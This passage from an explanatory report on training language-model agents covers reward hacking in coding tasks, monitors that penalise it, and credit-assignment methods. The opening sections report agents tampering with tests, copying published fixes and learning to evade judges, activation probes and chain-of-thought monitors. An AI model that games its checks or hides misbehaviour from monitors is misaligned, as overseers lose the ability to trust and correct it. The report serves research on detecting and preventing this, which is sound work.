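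| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate | Difference from 59.99%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution, such as the published patch | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Searching the software's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
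| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Altering tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Altering the test configuration or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |

The Qwen Team concludes that its precautions made several shortcuts less useful, but that actively looking for a solution still helped. The table is consistent with this conclusion but does not prove it. Agents may tamper with tests mainly when they are stuck on a hard task, which would lower the pass rate even if tampering helped. Published patches may be easier to find for well-known projects whose bugs are also easier to fix.

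Some of the flagged behaviour is also fairly innocent. In one example flagged as test tampering, the agent noted that it must not change the existing tests, then wrote its own test in a new file in the same folder. Penalising everything in the table would discourage some ordinary programming.

The team's training monitor examines the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and edits, its network accesses and its final patch. It compares these with a list of high-risk patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. When a run matches a pattern, the training method reduces the reward for the shortcut by penalising individual tokens, the pieces of text that the model generates. After each stage of training, another model reviews recent runs, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and recurring new shortcuts are added to the list.

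The team trained a model with and without this monitor and evaluated both on three sets of programming tasks. A "hacked" pass is one that the monitor flagged, and a "clean" pass is one that it didn't. The last column adds the two:

| Test | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
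| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a designer who looked only at that rate would have preferred the agent that cheated.

*The Verification Horizon* attributes these changes, in its introduction, to both the monitor and a filter for badly designed tasks. However, the comparison was between training with and without the monitor, so it doesn't separately estimate the filter's effect. The filter is a language-model judge that rejects tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. One such task had the instruction "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. In a separate experiment, filtering improved results on two of the three test sets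 and made little difference on the third, SWE-bench Verified. Filtering makes the reward fairer for honest agents but doesn't stop them from copying a solution.

A larger difficulty is that the monitor used in training also decided which passes were clean. If the agent learned a shortcut missing from the list, its passes would count as clean. Updating the list makes this less likely, but the 0.56 per cent rate still includes only detected hacks. The 20-point gain may also overstate the difference in programming ability, because an agent that looked up a fix it could have worked out gets no credit for a clean pass. The gap also depends on when training stops, because clean passes fell sharply late in the run without the monitor. Testing both agents with the network and history sealed, and with a monitor that wasn't used in training, would resolve most of these questions.

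### Attempted and successful exploits

A monitor that learns from examples needs a definition of cheating. Suppose an agent deletes a test that its code fails. The exploit succeeds only if the remaining tests pass, but the agent has done the same thing either way. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*HACKTRACE*, 2026) asked whether a monitor should learn to recognise all such attempts or only the successful ones.

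The study collected 173,561 runs in which the model Qwen3-8B solved programming problems in up to three rounds. In some runs it could edit the tests, and in others it could only read them. A language model labelled most of the runs from the final files and test results, and a rule labelled the rest. Hidden tests showed whether a passing solution was correct.

The monitors included classifiers that read the agent's activations, the internal numbers its neural network computes as it writes. The table gives results for one of these on problems with editable tests. Each figure is the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a run with the behaviour than to one without it on the same problem, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

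| Monitor trained on | Detecting attempts | Detecting successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 0.962 | 0.752 |
| Successful exploits only | 0.303 | 0.987 |

The monitor trained on successes usually rated attempts as less suspicious than honest work, partly because of how its training data was labelled. With editable tests, 11,003 training runs contained an attempt but only 294 succeeded, so more than 10,000 attempts counted as innocent. With read-only tests, where most attempts succeeded, the choice of label mattered much less.

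Labels for successes are best for counting false test results, but attempts are the more natural target for a penalty, because penalising failed attempts can take effect before the first success. Jiang and colleagues did not test this directly in their main training experiments, where all the penalties came from monitors trained on attempts.

Those experiments do show how much the size of the penalty matters. Passing the visible tests earned 1 and failing earned 0. The penalty was λ times the monitor's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. In one group of runs, with 16 random seeds per setting, the results on new problems were:

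| Penalty weight λ | Share of passes that cheated | Honest passes, as a share of attempts at a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, a cheating agent that the monitor detects with certainty still earns a reward of 0.5, more than an agent that tries honestly and fails. Strong penalties removed this advantage and produced more honest passes. Honest attempts were not always correct, however, and only about 16 to 17 per cent of attempts under the strong penalties were both honest and able to pass the hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without a penalty.

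The prompts made cheating unusually likely by telling the agent to pass "by any means necessary" and naming the available shortcuts. With read-only tests and a neutral prompt, the cheating rate was about 1 per cent. The experiment is a good test of whether a penalty can suppress frequent cheating, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents cheat.

### Learning to escape detection

The main objection to monitoring is that training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty, including conduct the monitor fails to recognise. Jiang and colleagues saw this with a simple detector that examined the words in the agent's files. Its detection score on passing runs fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by update 240, because the agent's shortcuts now contained few comments and the detector relied heavily on that text. Cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing runs in training.

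Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this problem in more detail in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, each with a known loophole. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that tested its solution. In the medical environment, it earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. In the third, it wrote short biographies and could earn more by adding many facts, including false ones. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds. The model wrote no separate reasoning, so the monitors judged its answers directly.

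The two monitors were a language-model judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Subtracting a penalty when either one flagged an answer gave limited protection in the coding environment, where most runs still learned to hack. The model got past the judge by making its hacks look legitimate. Compared with training without a monitor, training with the judge raised the share of hacks with an explanation after the code from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test cases from 5 to 21 per cent.

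The model trained against the probe first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Later its activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The ordinary reward was enough to cause this, even though the training method never gave the model direct information about how to fool the probe.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. To separate accuracy from vulnerability to exploitation, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some at random. With a simulated accuracy of 90 per cent, a hack earned a reward of 3.5 but incurred a penalty of 3 nine times out of ten, leaving 0.8 on average. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, allowing for failures and false alarms. This monitor did at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy, because its errors had no pattern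 for the model to exploit.

They also varied how strongly the monitor affected training. Weak penalties did not stop the hacking, while stronger ones suppressed more of it but encouraged evasion. With the strongest penalty, 40 per cent of runs degenerated, and the model gave only incorrect answers while its activations shifted to pass the monitor. An alternative is to drop flagged answers from training without penalising them. When a probe flagged the answers, this prevented the change in activations, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping answers flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

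Better designs helped. Wong and colleagues made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe that removed flagged answers. In the medical environment, both approaches reduced hacking to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe by only 9. That probe had detected 68 per cent of the hacks in its training data and about 30 per cent of those that emerged later.

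Jiang and colleagues trained their activation monitors on labelled runs of the same model in the same environment, whereas Wong and colleagues usually trained their probes on other data. This may be why Jiang and colleagues' monitors remained more effective. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own coding environment, it also suppressed hacking there, although the activations still shifted in runs that had not supplied its training data.

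### When reasoning stops being informative

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning can teach a model to hide them while it keeps misbehaving.

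In a later paper, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) cite several studies that found concealment when models were under pressure from a monitor, and one that found it when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. Their own experiments used no monitor in the reward. Instead, they gave three models instructions that contradicted the reward, for instance by asking for a short answer and rewarding a long one. The models learned to hack in 87 per cent of cases on average, but a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times as much as it allowed.

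Uninformative reasoning therefore does not prove that a model has learned to hide something from a monitor. These models mostly reasoned about the instruction, while training changed what they wrote after the reasoning. When Yan and Hewitt added a description of the actual reward to the prompt during training, the reasoning became considerably more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that even without such a description, reasoning sometimes becomes more informative early in training on checkable answers, though this depends strongly on the data.

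Grading the reasoning does not always have a visible effect either. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company broke its own policy by accidentally grading the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this moderately strong evidence against an important loss, because a huge effect would have been easy to see. The review estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that these models learned to leave power-seeking goals or similar concerns out of their reasoning.

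### Ways to limit evasion

One response is to penalise actions and leave the reasoning alone. The Qwen Team's monitor relies on logs of commands, files and network access, which would record an agent downloading a published fix. Such records are harder to explain away than a judge's general impression. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a program that searched each answer for a replacement test function would have found one however persuasive the accompanying explanation was. But someone has to know about an exploit in advance to write a check for it. Reasoning may still become less informative when it isn't penalised, since Wong and colleagues cite evidence that penalties on outputs alone can have this effect.

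*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards disclosure instead. The researchers add something to the prompt that may influence the answer, and the model gets the highest reward when its answer shows the influence and it acknowledges this in its reasoning. This could make monitoring easier, but it also makes the reward depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

Designers can also keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result. When Jiang and colleagues' agent learned to evade the word-based detector, an activation monitor not used in that training still flagged 96 per cent of the shortcuts. The approach worked less well for Wong and colleagues, whose training against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43 per cent and the accuracy of three other judges by 30 to 34 per cent. A reserve monitor is probably more useful if it relies on a different kind of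 evidence from the monitor used in training. Keeping it separate also takes care, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues.

Fixing flaws in the environment first leaves less cheating for a monitor to catch. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes graders that rebuild the agent's program from its source code and run it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the recorded reward. Because some of the official tests are public, the graders also use altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen. During development, the team tested the graders with submissions designed to pass without doing the work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes similar efforts to remove leaked solutions and hidden tests from other environments. These measures can't prevent all cheating, because some tasks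 need internet access and more capable agents may find shortcuts nobody anticipated.

Task difficulty also matters. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all of Wong and colleagues' coding runs when it could initially solve about 20 per cent of the problems, but in only 60 per cent of runs when it could initially solve 49 per cent. Honest attempts earned the reward more often on the easier problems, so hacking offered a smaller advantage.

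## Why does a single reward at the end make learning slow and noisy?

A single reward after the last step doesn't show which actions earned it. The agent can still learn by comparing many episodes, but it generally needs more of them when episodes are longer. This is the main practical argument for giving feedback along the way, even though agents can exploit step-by-step rewards.

### One reward for every action

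Language-model agents usually learn by a policy-gradient method. The policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s, where θ are the policy's adjustable numbers, such as neural network weights. Training moves θ along the gradient ∇J(θ), the direction that raises the expected reward J(θ) fastest.

To derive it, start with the probability of a whole trajectory τ, which multiplies the agent's choices by the environment's responses:

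P_θ(τ) = P(s_0) × π_θ(a_0|s_0) × P(s_1|s_0, a_0) × π_θ(a_1|s_1) × … × P(s_T|s_(T−1), a_(T−1))

The expected reward is the sum of P_θ(τ) R(τ) over all trajectories. Because ∇P equals P times ∇log P, its gradient is the expected value of R × ∇log P_θ(τ). The logarithm turns the long product into a sum. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the agent's choices remain:

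∇J(θ) = E[R × (∇log π_θ(a_0|s_0) + … + ∇log π_θ(a_(T−1)|s_(T−1)))]

Each ∇log π_θ is the change in θ that makes one action more likely, and the same R multiplies all T of them. A good episode therefore makes every action in it more likely, including the mistakes. Mistakes are followed by lower rewards on average, but this becomes clear only over many episodes.

If rewards are never negative, training makes even a poor episode's actions more likely, though less strongly than a good one's. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline b, so that R − b is positive for better-than-usual episodes and negative for worse ones. This does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 and b × ∇log π_θ therefore averages to zero. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* explains that the baseline may depend on the state, the step or what came before, but not on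 the action being evaluated. The course note *ESE650 Note2 Var reduction* derives the baseline that minimises the noise and finds it close to the expected return.

### A hundred yes-or-no choices

Suppose an agent answers 100 independent yes-or-no questions per episode, each correctly with probability 0.5, and its reward at the end, R, is the share it gets right. Each question has its own parameter, the log-odds of the right answer. For this parameter, ∇log π is 0.5 after a right answer and −0.5 after a wrong one. The learning signal for one question is ∇log π multiplied by the difference between the reward and any baseline.

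| Reward used for one question | Mean signal | Standard deviation | Episodes for a standard error of 10% of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared R, no baseline | 0.0025 | 0.25 | about 1,000,000 |
| Shared R, baseline 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | about 9,900 |
| 0.01 for answering this question correctly, no baseline | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 100 |

The mean is the same in every row because all three rewards have the same objective. The step rewards add up to R, so each policy gets the same total whether the reward comes at each step or all at the end. But the other 99 answers affect the shared reward far more than this one does. Even with the baseline, a single episode moves the parameter the right way only half the time. It moves it the wrong way 42 per cent of the time and leaves it unchanged the other 8 per cent. When the parameter is updated using its own step reward, it never moves the wrong way.

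The factor of about 100 comes from the number of questions. With ten questions, it would be about nine. The factor also depends on knowing that each answer affects only its own reward, and an agent's actions rarely have such limited effects. Opening the wrong file at step 3 may spoil everything that follows, so the agent has to count all later rewards towards that action.

When rewards arrive throughout a trajectory, the learner can ignore those that came before the action it is evaluating. OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that these earlier rewards add noise to the action's gradient estimate without changing its average. In the 100-question example, dropping them would halve the variance on average. A single final reward comes after every action, so there are no earlier rewards to drop.

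### Complete returns and bootstrapping

A better baseline is the value of the agent's current state, which is the expected return from that state. The agent has to estimate this value, and the two classical methods are averaging and bootstrapping. Averaging the complete returns of past episodes is correct on average, but each return includes the luck of everything that happened afterwards. Bootstrapping replaces the rest of the return with the estimate for the next state. This avoids most of the later noise, but any error in that estimate passes into the current one.

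A late reward makes bootstrapping slow. Suppose every episode follows the same 100 steps and ends with a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, and the learner moves each one a tenth of the way to its target. After the first episode, only the estimate for the last step has changed. The estimate for the first step stays at 0 for 99 episodes and takes about 1,000 to reach half its correct value. With complete returns it would take seven episodes, but the example favors them because nothing in it is random.

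The wait here is proportional to the delay, but *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the bias can grow exponentially with the delay. It also proves that, with complete returns, a delayed reward can make the estimates noisier for a number of states that grows exponentially with the delay. Many methods mix the two approaches and have some of each problem.

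### Moving the reward to earlier steps

Arjona-Medina and colleagues redistribute the final reward to earlier steps, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it to propagate back. They train a neural network with memory to predict the whole episode's return at every step, from the steps so far. An action's new reward is the change in this prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when the agent picks up a key, that step receives 0.7. After the last step, the agent receives any remaining difference between the prediction and the true return.

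The new rewards therefore add up to the original return in every episode, and the best policy stays the same. This holds even if the predictions are poor, though learning is then slower. Ideally, the expected future reward is zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward. Potential-based shaping also uses differences as rewards, but it keeps the original reward at the end, so the agent still has to learn from a delayed reward.

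"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" tested its method on small tasks with long delays. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the reward. The right pair loses 50 immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned this task faster than the alternatives, including several forms of reward shaping, and its lead grew steeply as the delay got longer.

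On 52 Atari games the results were more modest. Compared with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and had higher scores at the end of training in 29. It did considerably better in four games chosen for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling. The paper also warns that the network has trouble with very long sequences and may assign rewards to irrelevant steps.

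### Comparing several runs of one task

Language models are often trained without a learned value estimate. The network that produces this estimate, called a critic, may be as large as the model itself. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a critic takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, instead runs the agent several times on the same task and gives every token of a run the group-based advantage described earlier, which is the run's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the 100-question example, a large group would supply the baseline of 0.5, but each answer's credit would still depend on the other 99 answers.

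Tan and colleagues identify two weaknesses. One is this shared credit, and the other is that the group's average reflects the chance of success at the start of a run, which may be far from the chance later on. Suppose a quarter of runs succeed, but an agent that finds the right document early succeeds nine times in ten. Its later steps get as much credit as the search that found the document, although success was already likely by then. Very hard tasks are also a problem, because if every run in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

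### Judging actions by hindsight

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. After a run, the same model receives the successful outcome in its prompt and scores each action by how probable its words now are. Dividing this score by the average over the run gives a ratio ρ, which they limit to between 0.8 and 1.2. The action's hindsight value is

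Q_t = ρ_t × γ^(T−t) × R

with γ = 0.95. HCAPO standardises these values within the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. If the result for an action in a successful run is negative, it counts as zero, so hindsight can add credit there but not take it away. The model only has to score text it has already written, so this takes about 8 per cent of the training time.

The main tests were ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO achieved success rates of 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and 73.8 per cent on WebShop, compared with 77.6 and 66.1 per cent for GRPO. It also cut the steps agents needed on WebShop from about eight to six.

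However, when scoring actions in hindsight, the model readily rated the final cleaning of an object as useful but sometimes gave low scores to the steps that made it possible, such as walking to the right place or opening a cupboard. Averaging each action's value with that of the next action raised ALFWorld success further, to 96.9 per cent.

### Letting the agent cite its own decisive steps

In Self-Credit, the agent cites a few earlier turns as decisive whenever it summarises its history to save space, and again after its final answer. Yin and colleagues use these citations to change the size of the GRPO advantage for each turn.

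An agent could cite everything, so its citations are checked against other runs of the same task. Two searches match if they return largely the same documents. In a successful run, a cited turn normally gets 1.5 times the usual advantage. This rises to 2.5 times if at least two successful runs and no failed run cite a matching turn, and falls to 1 if a failed run also cites one. In a failed run, a turn gets a larger penalty, at first 1.5 times the usual one, if at least two failed runs and no successful run cite a matching turn. The extra penalty fades during training.

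The rule for turns that appear in both successful and failed runs prevents a bias. Suppose one run in four succeeds and gets an advantage of 1.5, while the other three get −0.5 each. A search that all four runs make gets 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0 in total, which is right because it made no difference. If only the successful run got extra credit for it, the total would be 0.75, and training would reinforce a useless search.

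On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult questions that take many searches, Qwen3-32B reached 47.0 per cent accuracy with Self-Credit, compared with 33.3 per cent with GRPO. Only some of this gain comes from better credit, because the GRPO agent had no summaries. An agent with summaries but uniform credit reached 36.9 per cent. When Yin and colleagues gave the extra credit to random turns instead, accuracy was 38.6 per cent, so it matters which turns the agent cites.

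### Measuring progress towards a known answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score each tool call by whether it brings the correct answer closer. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript after every call, and they measure how probable it finds the correct answer. From this they calculate a gap d, which shrinks as the answer becomes more probable. The credit for a call is

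δ_k = log(d_k / d_(k+1))

A call that halves the gap gets a reward of about 0.69, however large the gap is, and a call that leaves the gap unchanged gets 0. If three calls reduce the gap from 4 to 2, leave it at 2, and then reduce it to 0.5, their rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.39. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so calls that leave the gap unchanged don't raise the total.

But a search often finds only a link, and the gap shrinks when the agent opens the page. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two. In the example, the three calls get 0.65, 0.62 and 1.39. The empty second call gets nearly as much as the first because the useful third call follows it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation is no longer exact after this step. They add the averaged credit, with a weight of 0.2, to the GRPO advantage, and the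 last few calls also get an extra share of the final outcome.

One failed run shows the difference from GRPO. The agent had enough information to answer that two of three women shared the surname Bush, but it then searched an incomplete page for "Bush", found nothing and answered zero. That search received −4.05, while the first search of the run kept its 2.31. GRPO would have given both searches the same negative advantage.

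The table collects the gains over GRPO, in per cent:

| Method | Test | Model | GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | GAIA | Gemma4-E4B | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| Self-Credit | xBench-DeepSearch | Gemma4-E4B | 11.3 | 16.7 |
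| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| TRACE | Average of four search tests | Qwen3-4B | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| TRACE | Average of four search tests | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.5 | 38.1 |

The gains can't be compared across methods because the models, training data and test questions differ. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from an earlier paper instead of training that agent again. Self-Credit's BrowseComp-Plus results are based on 83 questions, so each question is worth 1.2 points. Still, finer credit did better in all ten comparisons, and several of the gains are large.

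### Could better credit affect last-moment tricks?

RUDDER, HCAPO and Self-Credit leave the task's reward unchanged but change how much of it each action receives. Under a final-state reward, the patch at step 96 still earns 0.95 and the repair 0.7. More precise credit should, if anything, help the agent learn the patch sooner. Suppose two of four runs do nothing, one repairs the service and one patches it by restarting it. GRPO reinforces every action in the patched run, including 95 steps of waiting. RUDDER's predictor would learn that the restart changes the outcome and give the reward to that step. A hindsight method would also credit the restart, because a restart looks very likely in a run that ends with a healthy service.

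Some details of these methods favour late actions. With HCAPO's discount of 0.95 per step, a restart at step 96 of 100 keeps 81 per cent of the final reward in its hindsight value, but the start of a repair at step 1 keeps less than 1 per cent. Comparing actions only with others at the same step would offset much of this difference, but Tan and colleagues also describe a comparison across all steps. Self-Credit automatically treats the last turn of a successful run as cited. In a search task, that turn is the answer and deserves credit, but in the service example it could be the patch.

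Only RUDDER's guarantee about the best policy is exact. HCAPO and Self-Credit rely on the model's own judgement and on fixed weights, so their average update need not point towards the highest expected reward. For example, when Yin and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated failures, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to search excessively and did not commit to an answer, which they attribute to over-optimising for the extra credit. Its accuracy fell to 26.5 per cent, slightly below GRPO's. The task reward had not changed, so the way a method distributes credit can itself create an exploit.

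TRACE does change the objective, because its progress credit does not depend on success. A call can earn credit even if every run in the group fails, so the agent can learn from tasks that give it no learning signal under GRPO. But the credits for individual calls add up to another final-state score, based on the probability the frozen model assigns to the answer at the end of the run. The agent earns the same total whether it finds the answer on the first call or the last. It might also raise this score by writing many candidate answers into its searches, though Tao and colleagues do not report this.

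*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Guide, a more explicitly path-based method. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to its reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1, so ten positive assessments are worth as much as completing a task with a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues introduce this reward only after 40 training steps, when the assessments have become more reliable, and phase it out between steps 70 and 80 because keeping it would bias the final policy. With Qwen3-4B, success on ALFWorld was 86.7 per cent under GRPO, 91.4 per cent when the agent wrote assessments without any reward for them, and 96.9 per cent with the temporary reward.

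### What step scores cost

A person or program has to score each step. In the 100-question example, reaching the same precision takes about 9,900 episodes with one score each or 100 episodes with 100 scores each, which is roughly 10,000 scores either way. If scoring one answer takes as much work as scoring a whole episode, step scores reduce the number of episodes needed but not the amount of judging. They are worthwhile when episodes take a lot of time or compute to run and judging takes little, as with HCAPO, where the model scores its own text in a single pass.

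Errors in the scores matter more than the price of the scores. If a judge marks a random tenth of the answers wrongly, the mean signal falls from 0.0025 to 0.002, but the errors average out over many episodes, so the agent only needs more of them. If the judge has the wrong answer key for five of the questions, the errors are biased and don't average out. The mean signal for those five is −0.0025, and more training makes the agent more certain of the wrong answers, so it ends up scoring 95 per cent. An agent that learned from a correct total would need far more episodes but could reach 100 per cent.

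TRACE's experiments suggest that this risk is real. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 35.6 per cent accuracy with a moderate weight on the progress credit, but only 31.1 per cent with the largest weight tested, little better than GRPO's 30.0. Spreading credit back over too many calls reduced accuracy to 28.9 per cent. These were single training runs, so small differences between them mean little. TRACE also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the same measure would work for a program spread over several files, which can be written correctly in many different ways.

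A biased score is harder to notice if the designer also uses it to evaluate the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, warns that step scores used in training and in testing may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. This is less of a problem for HCAPO, Self-Credit and TRACE, because their main results are based on completed tasks and correct answers.

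## Is learning from one score per episode harder in principle?

When an agent learns slowly from one score per episode, the training method may be inefficient, or the score may contain too little information for any method to learn quickly. Theorists distinguish these cases with upper bounds, which show that some algorithm can learn from a given number of episodes, and lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can learn from fewer than a given number.

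They usually measure learning in one of two ways. Sample complexity is the number of episodes or examples a learner needs to get within a chosen distance ε of the best result. Regret is the return an agent loses while it learns:

Regret(N) = (V\* − V_1) + (V\* − V_2) + … + (V\* − V_N)

Here V\* is the expected return of the best policy, and V_i is the expected return of the policy the agent uses in episode i. If the best policy earns 0.7 and the agent earns 0.5 for 100 episodes before finding it, the regret is 20. In many algorithms regret grows in proportion to √N, so running four times as many episodes doubles the total regret but halves the average regret per episode.

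### Recovering step rewards from their sum

An agent that sees only the sum of its rewards can work out many of the individual rewards by comparing episodes. Suppose a task has two kinds of step, with unknown rewards x and y. One episode contains two steps of the first kind and one of the second, and totals 0.9. Another contains one of the first and two of the second, and totals 1.2:

2x + y = 0.9
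x + 2y = 1.2

The solution is x = 0.2 and y = 0.5. If every episode contained equal numbers of both steps, the agent could learn only x + y. That sum would still be enough to choose a policy, provided no policy could change the ratio of the two steps.

Rewards usually vary by chance, so the equations don't agree exactly. Efroni and colleagues therefore use least squares, which picks the estimates that minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed totals. With S states and A actions there are S × A rewards to estimate. The agent also has to choose policies that make the equations informative. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove these upper bounds on regret:

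| Does the agent know how the environment responds? | How it explores | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Tries the policy with the highest plausible value | S·A·T·√N |
| Yes | Draws plausible rewards at random and acts on them | (S·A)^(3/2)·T·√N |
| No | Draws rewards at random, and is optimistic about the environment | S²·A^(3/2)·T^(3/2)·√N |

The first method has the best bound but takes too much computation to be practical. With 20 states and 5 actions, its bound guarantees an average loss below 10 per cent of the maximum return after about a million episodes. Doubling S·A quadruples the number of episodes needed. With a reward at every step, the best possible regret grows with the square root of S·A, so the number of episodes only doubles. This compares an upper bound for one algorithm with the best possible rate, so it may overstate how much harder it is to learn from only the sum.

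All three bounds are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than a fixed power of T, S and A. Efroni and colleagues note that a plain policy-gradient method can need exponentially many episodes when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. The method's poor exploration is the obstacle in such cases, since their own algorithms need far fewer episodes with the same feedback.

### One yes or no per episode

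Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the learner even less information. After each episode it receives only a good-or-bad label, which is partly random. Without further assumptions, learning long tasks this way would be infeasible. Two actions and 100 steps allow about 10^30 action sequences, and the label for one would give no information about the others.

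They therefore assume a logistic model. Each trajectory has a list of known features, such as which actions the agent took in which states, and a weighted sum z of these features determines the probability of a good label:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 5 gives 99.3 per cent. The agent has to learn the weights, and every episode provides information about them because all episodes share the same weights. Chatterji and colleagues assume limits on the sizes of the features and weights. Large weights make learning harder because labels become nearly certain. Raising the sum from 5 to 6 changes the probability by only about half a percentage point.

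Under these assumptions, regret again grows with √N, but the bound includes the number of features to the power 3.5. With one feature for each combination of ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 200 features, and the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only after more than 10^18 episodes. The algorithm may do far better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it would be practical.

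Computation is also difficult because the best policy may depend on the whole history. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version of the algorithm for cases where the features add up over the steps and some policy can explore each of them. Its regret grows slightly faster with N.

### When outcomes are almost as good as step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, call a single total reward per episode outcome supervision and a reward for each step process supervision. They prove that for a learner working offline from recorded episodes, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in T, if the data have good coverage.

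Coverage measures how well the recorded episodes represent the policies that the learner might choose. At each step, a new policy has some probability of reaching a given state and taking a given action there. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of this probability to the same probability in the data, across all steps, states, actions and policies. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and a new policy always takes the first action. If the state is just the step number, every ratio is at most 1/0.5 = 2. But the new policy's full sequence of actions is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely under that policy as in the data. Earlier analyses of outcome data depended on this ratio for whole sequences.

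Jia and colleagues show that the smaller one is enough. The learner fits step rewards to the totals in half of the data by least squares, fills in the missing rewards in the other half, and then runs any standard offline method. If it chooses among M candidate reward models and accepts a probability δ of failure, the number of episodes that suffices for an error of ε is proportional to

T³ × C × log(M/δ) / ε²

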